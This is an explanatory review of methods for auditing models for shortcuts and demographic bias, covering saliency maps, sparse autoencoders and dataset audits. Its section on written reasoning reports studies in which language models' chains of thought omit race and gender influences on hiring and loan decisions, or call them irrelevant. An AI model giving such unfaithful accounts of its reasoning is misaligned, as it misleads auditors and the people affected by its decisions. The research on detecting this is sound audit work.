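Some of the importance assigned to the watermark may be legitimate. A network might process a watermark to detect the animal behind it, and networks trained without watermarks did lose some accuracy when one appeared. But the similarity between the 80/20 and 50/50 networks undermines the usual account of the horse pictures. The watermark in those pictures did differ between the classes, but the heat map might have highlighted it even if the classifier's prediction had not depended on it. A developer would have to remove the watermark and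 check whether the prediction changed.

Combining many heat maps may work better than reading them one at a time. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes networks that learned to tell zebras from horses, with a watermark on some of the zebras. The summaries ranked parts of the picture, such as the eyes, by importance across many images. The watermark stood out clearly once about 15% of the training zebras had it. This is compatible with Clark and colleagues' finding of slightly but consistently more importance on the watermark in networks that relied on it, since averaging can reveal a difference too small to see in one map. However, the test images in the zebra experiment all had the watermark.

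### Mapping a shortcut that someone already suspects

If the auditor can name a possible shortcut, a sound network for comparison becomes feasible. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, use this to map where in an image a network may be relying on a known attribute, such as the patient's sex. They train two more networks on data in which the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated. One predicts the label and serves as the reference, and the other predicts the attribute. For each test image:

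1. They make a heat map from each of the three networks, divide it into a grid and rank the squares by importance.
2. They use regression to remove whatever the reference network's ranks can predict from the ranks of the audited network and the attribute network.
3. They calculate the correlation between what is left of the two. A positive correlation suggests that the audited network looks where one would look to identify the attribute, beyond what the task requires.

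The correlation is a sum over the squares, so they can work out how much each square adds to it:

contribution of a square = z(audited) × z(attribute)

where each z is the square's remaining rank on a standard scale. The squares with positive contributions form the shortcut map. An algorithm then sorts the images into groups with similar maps, since a shortcut may appear in different places in different images. The team's earlier method, in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), made a single map for the whole dataset, which could hide such differences.

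One of the five tests used chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs. In the training data, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had the condition. The accuracy of networks trained on this data differed by 37 to 41 percentage points between the best and worst combinations of sex and diagnosis, compared with 10 to 12 points for the reference networks. The shortcut maps concentrated on the shadow of the breasts and areas below the lungs, while the maps of task-related evidence concentrated on the lungs.

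Achara and colleagues tested the maps by covering the eighth of each image that, according to the maps, contributed most to the shortcut. For one type of network, this narrowed the accuracy gap on the chest X-rays by 7 points, whereas covering random squares widened it by 23. For the other type, it narrowed the gap by 6 points, but so did covering random squares. On bird photographs, where the shortcut was the background, covering the shortcut squares slightly widened the gap. The experiments therefore give the maps some support, but how much varies with the network and the task.

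The groups can also help an auditor decide which images to inspect. When the researchers ranked new images by the error rate of each image's group, the top 20% contained well over 20% of the errors.

Like a matched or stratified test, the method needs recorded data on a suspected attribute. It examines only one attribute at a time. A square can contribute to a map because both networks give it unexpectedly little importance, so Achara and colleagues warn against reading the maps as measures of absolute importance or as causal evidence.

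### Do heat maps protect doctors from a flawed model?

Explanations might still be useful if they helped doctors recognise bad predictions for individual patients. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a randomised trial of this idea. Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and adding explanations did not prevent the harm. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but clinicians did not use this clue.

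*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that clinicians generally rated heat maps as understandable and trustworthy. But in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, heat maps barely improved accuracy, which was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. When a map led a surgeon to change a decision, the new decision was wrong 31% of the time.

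Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested without doctors whether the maps contained a usable warning. They trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each finding, they divided the chest's share of the saliency map's importance by its share of the image area. If the chest fills 60% of an image and receives 90% of the importance, the result is 1.5.

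For one of the networks, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct and false findings. Adding this measure to a detector based on the network's confidence never raised its AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse. At a given confidence, findings with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong at the NIH but more likely to be right in Hanoi.

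That network's confidence alone was a better guide than its heat maps, though a modest one. In Hanoi, 57% of its positive findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it to 50%. A heat map centred on the chest offers little reassurance, because the evidence behind a false finding usually lies in the chest too, and so can a shortcut such as the shadow of a breast.

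## Do language models' stated reasons or internal features reveal what drives their predictions?

A heat map doesn't explain why an area matters, but a language model can write out reasons for its answer. Developers call this text the chain of thought, and reading it is the easiest way to audit such a model. Researchers can also ignore the text and examine the model's activations. They have tested both approaches mainly on race and gender, because they can change only a name or pronoun in a document and see whether the decision changes.

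### What written reasoning leaves out

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen 111 real résumés for jobs in information technology. They varied names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, race and gender made almost no difference. The researchers then added realistic details, such as Meta's public description of its company culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants. With these details, the models consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points.

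Neither keyword searches nor a review by another language model found any mention of race or gender in the written reasoning of three commercial models with significant gaps. Karvonen and Marks then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason before answering. It recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never cited a demographic factor. In one pair of otherwise identical résumés, it described Tamika Williams's skills from government IT work as transferable and recommended an interview, but counted the same experience against Todd Baker.

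The instruction not to discriminate may have discouraged the models from mentioning race, but real employers would probably include such an instruction too. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems, which a model cannot solve without working through the steps. In résumé screening, a model can give a plausible justification for either decision.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found similar omissions in seven models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They counted an influence as undisclosed if changing it altered the decisions significantly and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. The undisclosed effects of gender, race and religion ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many undisclosed influences on the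 loan task as a comparable model without reasoning training.

Grok 4.1 Fast was an exception, mentioning one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a model can mention a factor without disclosing its influence. Grok's reasoning on loan applications described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which would mislead a reader if those details had changed the decision.

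A short explanation may also omit an influence because it is small. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) had seven models choose among five invented doctors and give a reason in one or two sentences. Raising a doctor's patient rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased the chance of a recommendation by 31.4 percentage points, while a female name added 2.5 points. The models mentioned gender or ethnicity in at most 0.03% of their reasons. A person who chose mainly on ratings might also leave out such a minor factor, but an auditor could read thousands of these reasons without learning that gender had any effect.

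An auditor should investigate if the reasoning cites race, but shouldn't conclude that race had no influence just because the reasoning omits it. Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the stated reasoning of newer models may be more or less complete.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in a model's activations usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. It approximates the activations x as a weighted sum:

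x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here z₁ measures how active the first feature is, d₁ is the pattern of activations that this feature stands for, and b is a constant. In a common version, the autoencoder learns the patterns, and a rule for calculating the z values, by minimising:

squared error of the approximation + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The second term penalises active features, so most z values end up at zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

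To interpret a feature, researchers collect the passages where it is most active and ask a person or another language model what those passages have in common, so the answer depends on which passages they collect. *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) describes a feature that a public database labelled as references to vehicle maintenance and repairs, but that was active on heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

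Researchers can also test what a feature does by changing its z value. **Steering** raises the value and rebuilds the activations from the altered sum. **Ablation** sets the value to zero. If the model's answers change, the feature can influence them.

### A race feature in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace searched for features related to race in two small open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They used discharge summaries from MIMIC, the Boston intensive-care database, for adults who had reported their race as Black or white. For each summary, they recorded the highest value that each of about 16,000 features reached in the text. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's race from these values and picked the feature with the largest weight.

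In both models, this feature was strongly active on phrases such as "African American". Only 4.3% of the summaries stated the patient's race, yet the feature alone distinguished Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. These figures don't prove that the models inferred race from other details. For example, if one patient in ten were Black and only Black patients' summaries stated race, a feature active only on those statements would flag 43% of Black patients and no white ones, giving an AUC of about 0.72.

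The other words that activated the feature are better evidence of an association. Some referred to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). Others referred to cocaine, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

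They then gave the Gemma models 500 accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering with the race feature increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Steering with features for white identity decreased it by 1 point in the smaller model and increased it by 9 points in the larger one.

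The prompt required each answer to begin with the patient's race, so readers would often have seen "African American" on the first line, but none of the explanations that followed mentioned race. One cited stress and medication for a mental health condition instead.

It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from race itself. The feature was also active on cocaine and incarceration, so steering may have introduced those ideas too. Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced on 100 other cases. The comparison with white identity is also imperfect because it used later layers. In the middle layers, the candidate features responded to any use of "white", including "white blood cell". The experiment shows that the feature can change predictions about patients, but not how much a patient's race would matter in ordinary use.

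### Ablation on invented and real patients

Ahsan and Wallace first tested ablation on a simple task. They asked the models to invent patients with a given condition, 500 per condition, and counted how many were Black.

| Condition | Model | No intervention | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Race feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
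| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation reduced the share more than the instruction did. Fibroids and gestational hypertension are more common among Black women, so a lower share is not necessarily more accurate, but 85% to 99% is a clear exaggeration.

The more realistic tasks used real accounts of hospital stays. The researchers inserted "African-American" or "white" into each and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of the same conditions. They also tested both models on 100 written cases about whether to prescribe pain medication. Changing the patient's race shifted the answers in all five tests. The largest shift was for fibroids, where the log-odds of "yes" were 0.51 higher for Black patients, enough to raise a 20% chance to 29%.

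This time ablation barely helped, even though the researchers removed every race-related feature they had found (seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one). The racial gap shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, and did not change in the other three tests. Ablating features in five layers instead of one made little difference. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests, but on cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made "yes" more likely for white patients.

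Race still affected the answers after ablation, so it must have influenced them through something other than the ablated features. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in realistic notes the models represent race across many features and mix it with clinical concepts. An auditor who ablated the race features and saw no change would therefore be wrong to conclude that race played no part.

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) found that ablating one set of features in Gemma 2 9B reduced the model's tendency to link professions with race by 34%. The features that most influenced the model's answers tended to be active on formal or technical language, not on words for demographic groups, so a search for features with racial labels would have missed them. But ablating another set made the model's estimates of how much education each profession requires 75.5% more distorted.

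Conversely, a model can contain an association that has little effect on its answers. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that users' stated race or gender changed the models' internal estimates of their expertise but largely did not affect the reading level of the replies.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with an edit that does not use a sparse autoencoder. They averaged a model's activations over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages to define a direction for race. They then moved the activations to the midpoint along that direction:

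new activations = old activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

They did the same for gender. In the four open models they edited, the gaps in interview rates were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group from a college such as Morehouse, where most students are Black, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college. The clinical and hiring studies used different tasks and model sizes, so they do not show which method is better in general.

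### Are sparse autoencoders better at discovery?

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts that nobody specified in advance. They attribute the disappointing results to using autoencoders on concepts that researchers already know. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which classifiers did no better with the autoencoder's features than with the original activations. Peng and colleagues would expect this, because the features only approximate the activations and so lose some information.

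But when researchers don't yet know what to look for, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features gives them candidates to test. One team used a sparse autoencoder to find topics that predicted how many readers would engage with a news headline. Researchers can check this by labelling the headlines by topic and comparing engagement directly. They no longer need the feature after that, so it does not matter much if it misses some cases.

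*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what happens when the data change. It cites a refusal feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text, which did not generalise to ordinary web text. It also describes imaginary training data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active on the male doctors could represent either "doctor" or "male", and no example from those data can distinguish the two. The race feature is similarly ambiguous, because it could represent race alone or a broader stereotype that includes crime and drugs.

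The clinical study fits both arguments. Ahsan and Wallace were looking for a feature that represents race, but they discovered that it also responds to incarceration. Ablation, which acts on a known concept, worked on invented patients but mostly failed when the task changed.

A sparse autoencoder may also miss most of a model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. On real activations, autoencoders with partly random parameters scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 30% of features reappear when researchers retrain the same autoencoder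 from a different random start.

Sparse autoencoders are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about what drives a model's predictions, provided that someone tests each one by changing the text and checking whether the model's decisions change. Finding no worrying features is weak evidence that the model is sound.

### Why a feature does not identify its cause

Even a confirmed association does not show what in the training data produced it. The race feature might respond to mentions of cocaine because of news reports or crime fiction. Or, if hospitals tested Black patients for drugs more often than white patients, medical texts would link Black patients with cocaine even if both groups used it equally. The testing policy would then be a hidden cause of the association.

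Comparing a language model with its training text does not necessarily reveal what drives its predictions. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, studied a model trained on MIMIC notes. Of 32 significant associations between demographic groups and words, 21 were the reverse of what the word frequencies in the notes would suggest. For example, "refused" was about twice as common in notes on Black patients as in notes on white patients, but the model assigned it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man.

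Soetan concludes that the model generated most of the bias itself. But if clinical notes seldom state a patient's race, the model would rarely have seen "Black" and "refused" together, even if "refused" appeared often in Black patients' notes. ClinicalBERT also began as a general language model, so some associations may come from its earlier training.

Comparing the same model at different stages of training gives better evidence. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on hiring decisions in 177 occupations. Post-trained models, which developers have taught to follow instructions and human preferences, chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten before-and-after pairs, post-training increased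 the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the disadvantage for disabled candidates. Post-training therefore accounts for most of these effects, which an auditor might have attributed to text from the web.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause of the disability penalty in the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model. In the safety portion of that data, text advocating equality for disabled people was 34% less common than similar text about gender and 40% less common than text about race. This imbalance could explain the penalty, but the evidence is a correlation. To test the explanation, researchers would have to rebalance the data, repeat the post-training and see whether the penalty shrank. Outsiders can seldom do this because, as *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) notes, developers rarely disclose their training data.

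## Can an automated search find shortcuts nobody has named?

Matched tests and edited inputs can check whether a variable is a shortcut only after someone suspects it. Several methods now search for possible shortcuts automatically, either in the training data or in a trained model.

### Auditing the data before training

A model can use an attribute as a shortcut only if the attribute predicts the label and the model can detect it in the input. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) call these properties utility and detectability in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. Their method, G-AUDIT, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, measures both for every attribute recorded alongside the data, such as the clinic or the year.

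Utility is the mutual information between an attribute A and the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no label with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 0 when the label is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty left about the label Y after learning the attribute A.

For example, doctors may be more likely to place a ruler beside a mole if it looks suspicious. Here is an invented set of 1,000 skin photographs:

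| | Malignant | Benign | Share malignant | Uncertainty about the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 120 | 80 | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| No ruler | 80 | 720 | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| All photographs | 200 | 800 | 20% | 0.72 bits |

A fifth of the photographs contain a ruler, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.47 = 0.57 bits. The ruler's utility is 0.72 − 0.57 = 0.15 bits, or 21% of the original uncertainty.

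To measure detectability, the auditor trains another model to predict the attribute from the input, then calculates the mutual information between its predictions Â and the true values:

detectability = H(A) − H(A | Â)

The auditor repeats the training on different parts of the data, so that the prediction for each record comes from a model that did not train on it. Drenkow and colleagues also rescale both measures to a maximum of 1 and adjust them for chance.

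This formula can give a misleading answer. Suppose someone crops every ruler out of the photographs. A model could still predict where the rulers had been by recognising malignant moles and guessing "ruler" for each one. If it recognised them perfectly, the formula would give 0.15 bits, although no ruler is visible. Data AUDIT, the predecessor of G-AUDIT, avoids this by holding the label fixed:

detectability given the label = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

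The model in this example predicts a ruler for every malignant mole and for no benign ones. Within each group, its predictions don't distinguish photographs with a ruler from those without, so the result is 0. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) tested the correction with a made-up artefact that they assigned more often to malignant moles. Networks predicted the artefact well above chance, but the corrected measure was indistinguishable from zero.

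G-AUDIT makes a similar correction by training a separate predictor for each value of the label. This is appropriate when the label affects the input, as when a disease changes what a photograph shows. When the input determines the label, as when people read a text and label it, the label is a collider, and holding it fixed could create a false association. Drenkow and colleagues leave the correction out in that case.

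### What the data audits found

Pavlak and colleagues planted artefacts in 7,387 skin photographs and varied how strongly each was associated with malignancy. Data AUDIT detected the artefact in 32 of 36 combinations. The other four used light image compression, which barely affected the classifiers. Among the photographs' real attributes, the collection an image came from was the greatest concern, with higher utility and detectability than rulers or skin tone. Pavlak and colleagues knew of no earlier report of this problem.

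G-AUDIT produced a similar surprise on a larger collection of 25,331 skin photographs:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the top three attributes. Drenkow and colleagues had resized every photograph to the same dimensions, but a network could still predict the original height and width. These dimensions are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic.

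To estimate how much harm such an attribute could do, they added an obvious artificial mark with a similar utility, trained a classifier, and tested it on images in which the mark pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The AUC fell by about 0.2, which is a rough upper limit on the harm. The test does not show that a classifier trained on the original photographs would use their dimensions.

The method also worked on text and tables. In one text dataset, annotators had checked 5,201 passages from medical records for stigmatising language. Clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

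The table came from MIMIC and covered 34,386 intensive-care patients. Many of the most detectable attributes indicated that a measurement was missing. More detectable attributes also tended to be easier to recover from the inner layers of a network trained to predict death (rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.92). This supports the detectability measure, though a network can contain information about an attribute without using it.

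G-AUDIT can rank only the attributes that someone recorded. It also can't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate predictor, so an expert has to review the ranking. A patient's age, for instance, is medically relevant to skin cancer.

### Grouping a model's heat maps

Two models trained on the same data may use different shortcuts, and a data audit would give both the same list. One of the first automated searches of a trained model was SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, applied to a standard set of photographs. It works in four steps:

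1. Make a heat map for every image in a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to group similar maps.
4. Show the most clearly separated groups to a person, who decides whether each reflects a sensible way to recognise the class.

The well-known example of the horse watermark comes from this study. For an older type of classifier, the groups showed four ways of recognising a horse: the horse and rider, the hurdles around them, a watermark naming the source in upright pictures, and the same watermark in wide ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the classifier depended on the watermark. Removing it weakened the prediction of "horse", and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

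SpRAy then found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps by eye. A neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make each picture square. The padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

The method depends on a shortcut producing a distinctive pattern in the heat maps of many images. If the shortcut has no consistent appearance, or affects only a few images, the clustering may not separate it.

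### Asking a language model for candidates

UNMASK searches for shortcuts in text classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested it mainly on a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The search has five stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each with a rule that a computer can run. One rule is true if the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". The model proposed 625 patterns.
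2. The software merges near-duplicates, and language models check and repair faulty rules. This left 172.
3. Statistical tests look for an association between each rule and each label, first in one part of the data and then in another. The software discards rules that are true of almost every example with a label or that predict the label poorly, and keeps the ten with the highest scores.
4. The software selects examples in which the rule is true but points to the wrong label. If the classifier chooses that label unusually often, the rule goes on to the last stage. All ten did.
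5. A language model edits examples so that the rule is no longer true but the correct answer stays the same, and a second language model checks the edits.

For instance, if the sentences are "The shop was open all day" and "The shop was not open", the editor could change the second to "The shop was closed". It still contradicts the first but no longer contains "not". The effect of an edit is:

effect = P(label | edited text) − P(label | original text)

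Ravuru and Srivastava count a shortcut as used if the average effect is a statistically significant fall of more than 3 percentage points. They audited 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct answer.

By this standard, the older language model BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and a related model, RoBERTa, used six. Both treated shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. Removing the most common form of this overlap lowered the predicted probability that one sentence follows from the other by 15 points. Three patterns affected only BERT, even though both classifiers had trained on the same data.

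The pattern with the strongest statistical association failed the last stage for both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. They may be right, but this example is weak evidence. The average effect was a fall of 7.4 points, larger than for two patterns that passed. The pattern held for only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples for the effect to reach statistical significance.

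As a check against false alarms, they ran the search on film reviews. The statistics selected rules based on words such as "brilliant" and "stupid". Only 13 of these rules had enough examples for the last stage, and none passed it. The edits had to preserve the review's opinion, so a classifier that understood the rest of the review would not need the particular word. This check used only one classifier design and one training run per dataset.

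The search also found ten patterns in a classifier of toxic online comments. Six involved names of demographic groups, and these six covered all but two ("male" and "female") of the eight identities that human annotators had labelled. A simpler search for single words found only insults.

Insults also had the largest effect in UNMASK's results. Removing words such as "idiot" lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 67 percentage points in one training run. But an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, so relying on insults is hardly a shortcut. The last stage tests whether a classifier relies on a pattern, but a person still has to judge whether it should. The size of the effect is uncertain because the edits often removed several patterns at once.

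UNMASK can find only shortcuts that the language model proposes and that a short rule can express. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this excludes shortcuts based on topic or style. In another dataset, none of 95 candidates passed the statistical tests, and the researchers could not tell whether the data had no shortcuts or only ones that their rules could not describe.

### Describing what a sound classifier hears

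Images and recordings contain no words for a rule to match, so Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, turn the evidence behind a prediction into text. They mask parts of a clip to find which moments affect the classifier most, then silence everything except the most important 10%. Six audio-language models describe what remains. Another language model reads the descriptions of 30 clips per class and lists up to five recurring sounds specific to that class. A sound stays on the final list if at least three of the six audio models support it.

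The researchers tested this on five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips with both sounds and another on clips without the second sound. Four of the five classifiers trained on both sounds did significantly worse without the second one, which shows that they had learned to use it.

| Target sound | Accompanying sound | Did the classifier use it? | What the search reported |
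|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | Yes | Laughter |
| Car | Male speech | Yes | Male speech |
| Liquid | Female speech | Yes | Speaking |
| Bird | Wind | Yes | Continuous sound |
| Dog | Clock | No | No clock |

The search produced clear names for three of the four learned shortcuts. It called the fourth, wind, "continuous sound", which might lead someone to the wind if they listened to the clips. One of the six audio models output "wind", but the others did not, so the search lost the more precise name.

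Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, meaning that the search never named an accompanying sound that the classifier had not learned to use. But it did name other unexpected sounds. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, these included "explosion", which was probably misidentified applause; "beep", which may have come from abruptly cut music; and "crowd noise". Because 21 of the 30 clips had crowd-related labels, "crowd noise" may have been a real shortcut. An auditor who did not know which sound to expect would have to investigate all three.

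Requiring detectors to agree can reduce false alarms, but it can also miss weak shortcuts. *ShortKit-ML* combines shortcut detectors for medical images. In its tests on artificial data, three of 12 detectors reported a shortcut when there was none, and requiring at least seven to agree removed these false alarms. But only five detected the weakest planted shortcut, so the same requirement would have missed it.

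Researchers are also developing open-ended searches for shortcuts in models that process images. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses captions and language models to look for unexpected associations in models that combine images and text. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) proposes candidate shortcuts from a network's activations. Neither method needs labels for the shortcut.

### Why planted shortcuts may be easier to find

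Researchers often test these methods on shortcuts that they planted or already knew about, as in the experiments on heat maps, so that they can check the answer. The results may overstate how well the methods find natural shortcuts.

Planted shortcuts are often strong and simple. In the audio experiment, the accompanying sound was in every clip of the target class and in no clips of other classes. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on shortcuts of varying complexity. SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of the background behind a small square. It produced no usable groups when the task was to identify blond hair and the shortcut was the person's gender. A network can infer gender from a beard, make-up or the shape of the chin, so gender has no single location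 or appearance in a photograph.

Delzer and Bender's test was harsh in that most of their datasets had only 1,000 images, and as few as ten of those images showed a given exception to the pattern. But SpRAy was also only moderately accurate on a natural shortcut with more exceptions, the size of ovarian follicles in microscope images. It labeled 63% to 97% of the images correctly, depending on the group.

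Knowing the shortcut in advance also helps researchers choose settings and interpret results. Automatic clustering almost never gave Delzer and Bender usable groups, so they tried many settings and drew the groups by hand. They doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have obtained the same results. Similarly, researchers can more easily connect "continuous sound" with wind if they planted the wind themselves.

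In UNMASK's main test, the language model may also have had some of the answers in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier research had established which shortcuts they use. The language model's training data probably included web text about the role of shared words and negation in this task, so rediscovering these shortcuts is weak evidence that it could propose one that nobody has described.

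Tests with a single correct answer can also make a method look worse than it is. In Delzer and Bender's test, the intended answer was the hospital's colour tint, but SpRAy grouped some of the tissue images by a black bar. The bar appeared only on images of healthy tissue, so the network may have been using it as well.

The aeroplane padding and the source of the skin photographs are better evidence that an automated search can find new shortcuts, because nobody had planted them. But they can't be used to estimate how often a search succeeds, because nobody knows how many other shortcuts those data contain.

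### Would a search have found the asthma problem?

Asthma was recorded in the pneumonia data, so a data audit could have included it, but it would probably have ranked low. Suppose that 5% of patients had asthma and that 7.4% of them died, compared with 11% of the others, as in the earlier example. Knowing who had asthma would then remove only about 0.1% of the uncertainty about who died. Utility measures how much an attribute helps across the whole dataset, so a pattern that endangers a small group can have a very low score.

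Utility also doesn't show the direction of an association, so an auditor would have to look at the death rates to learn that asthma seemed protective. And if 64% of asthmatic patients had gone to intensive care, the share at which the association vanished in that example, the utility would have been zero. Drenkow and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means that related variables always share some information.

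A search like UNMASK might have done better, because a language model could easily have proposed asthma for the researchers to test on their neural network. But the test would not have pointed to intensive care as a possible reason.

G-AUDIT can examine a treatment that the model never receives as an input, if the hospital recorded it. In the MIMIC data, the use of ventilators and drugs such as dopamine was highly detectable from patients' other records. The pneumonia data had no record of the treatment. In the worked example, hospitals chose patients for intensive care at random, so no one could infer from the inputs who received it.

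## Can statistics detect a cause that was never recorded?

Causal statistics has several methods for investigating why data contain a suspicious pattern, but none works on a single set of records without further assumptions, because different causes can produce identical records.

### Two causal models with identical data

Suppose a hospital has records on 2,000 pneumonia patients. Of the 1,000 who take a vitamin supplement, 80 die (8%). Of the 1,000 who don't, 100 die (10%). The records contain nothing else, and at least two causal models fit them.

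**Direct effect (supplement → survival).** The supplement lowers a patient's risk of death from 10% to 8%.

**Hidden common cause (supplement ← exercise → survival).** The supplement has no effect on survival. People who exercise are more likely to take it, and their risk of death is 5%, compared with 15% for people who don't exercise.

| | Take the supplement | Don't take it |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 700 patients, 35 deaths | 500 patients, 25 deaths |
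| Don't exercise | 300 patients, 45 deaths | 500 patients, 75 deaths |
| All patients | 1,000 patients, 80 deaths | 1,000 patients, 100 deaths |

The hospital has only the bottom row, which is the same under both models. But the models predict different numbers of deaths if all 2,000 patients took the supplement. Deaths would fall from 180 to 160 if the supplement has a direct effect, and would stay at 180 if it doesn't.

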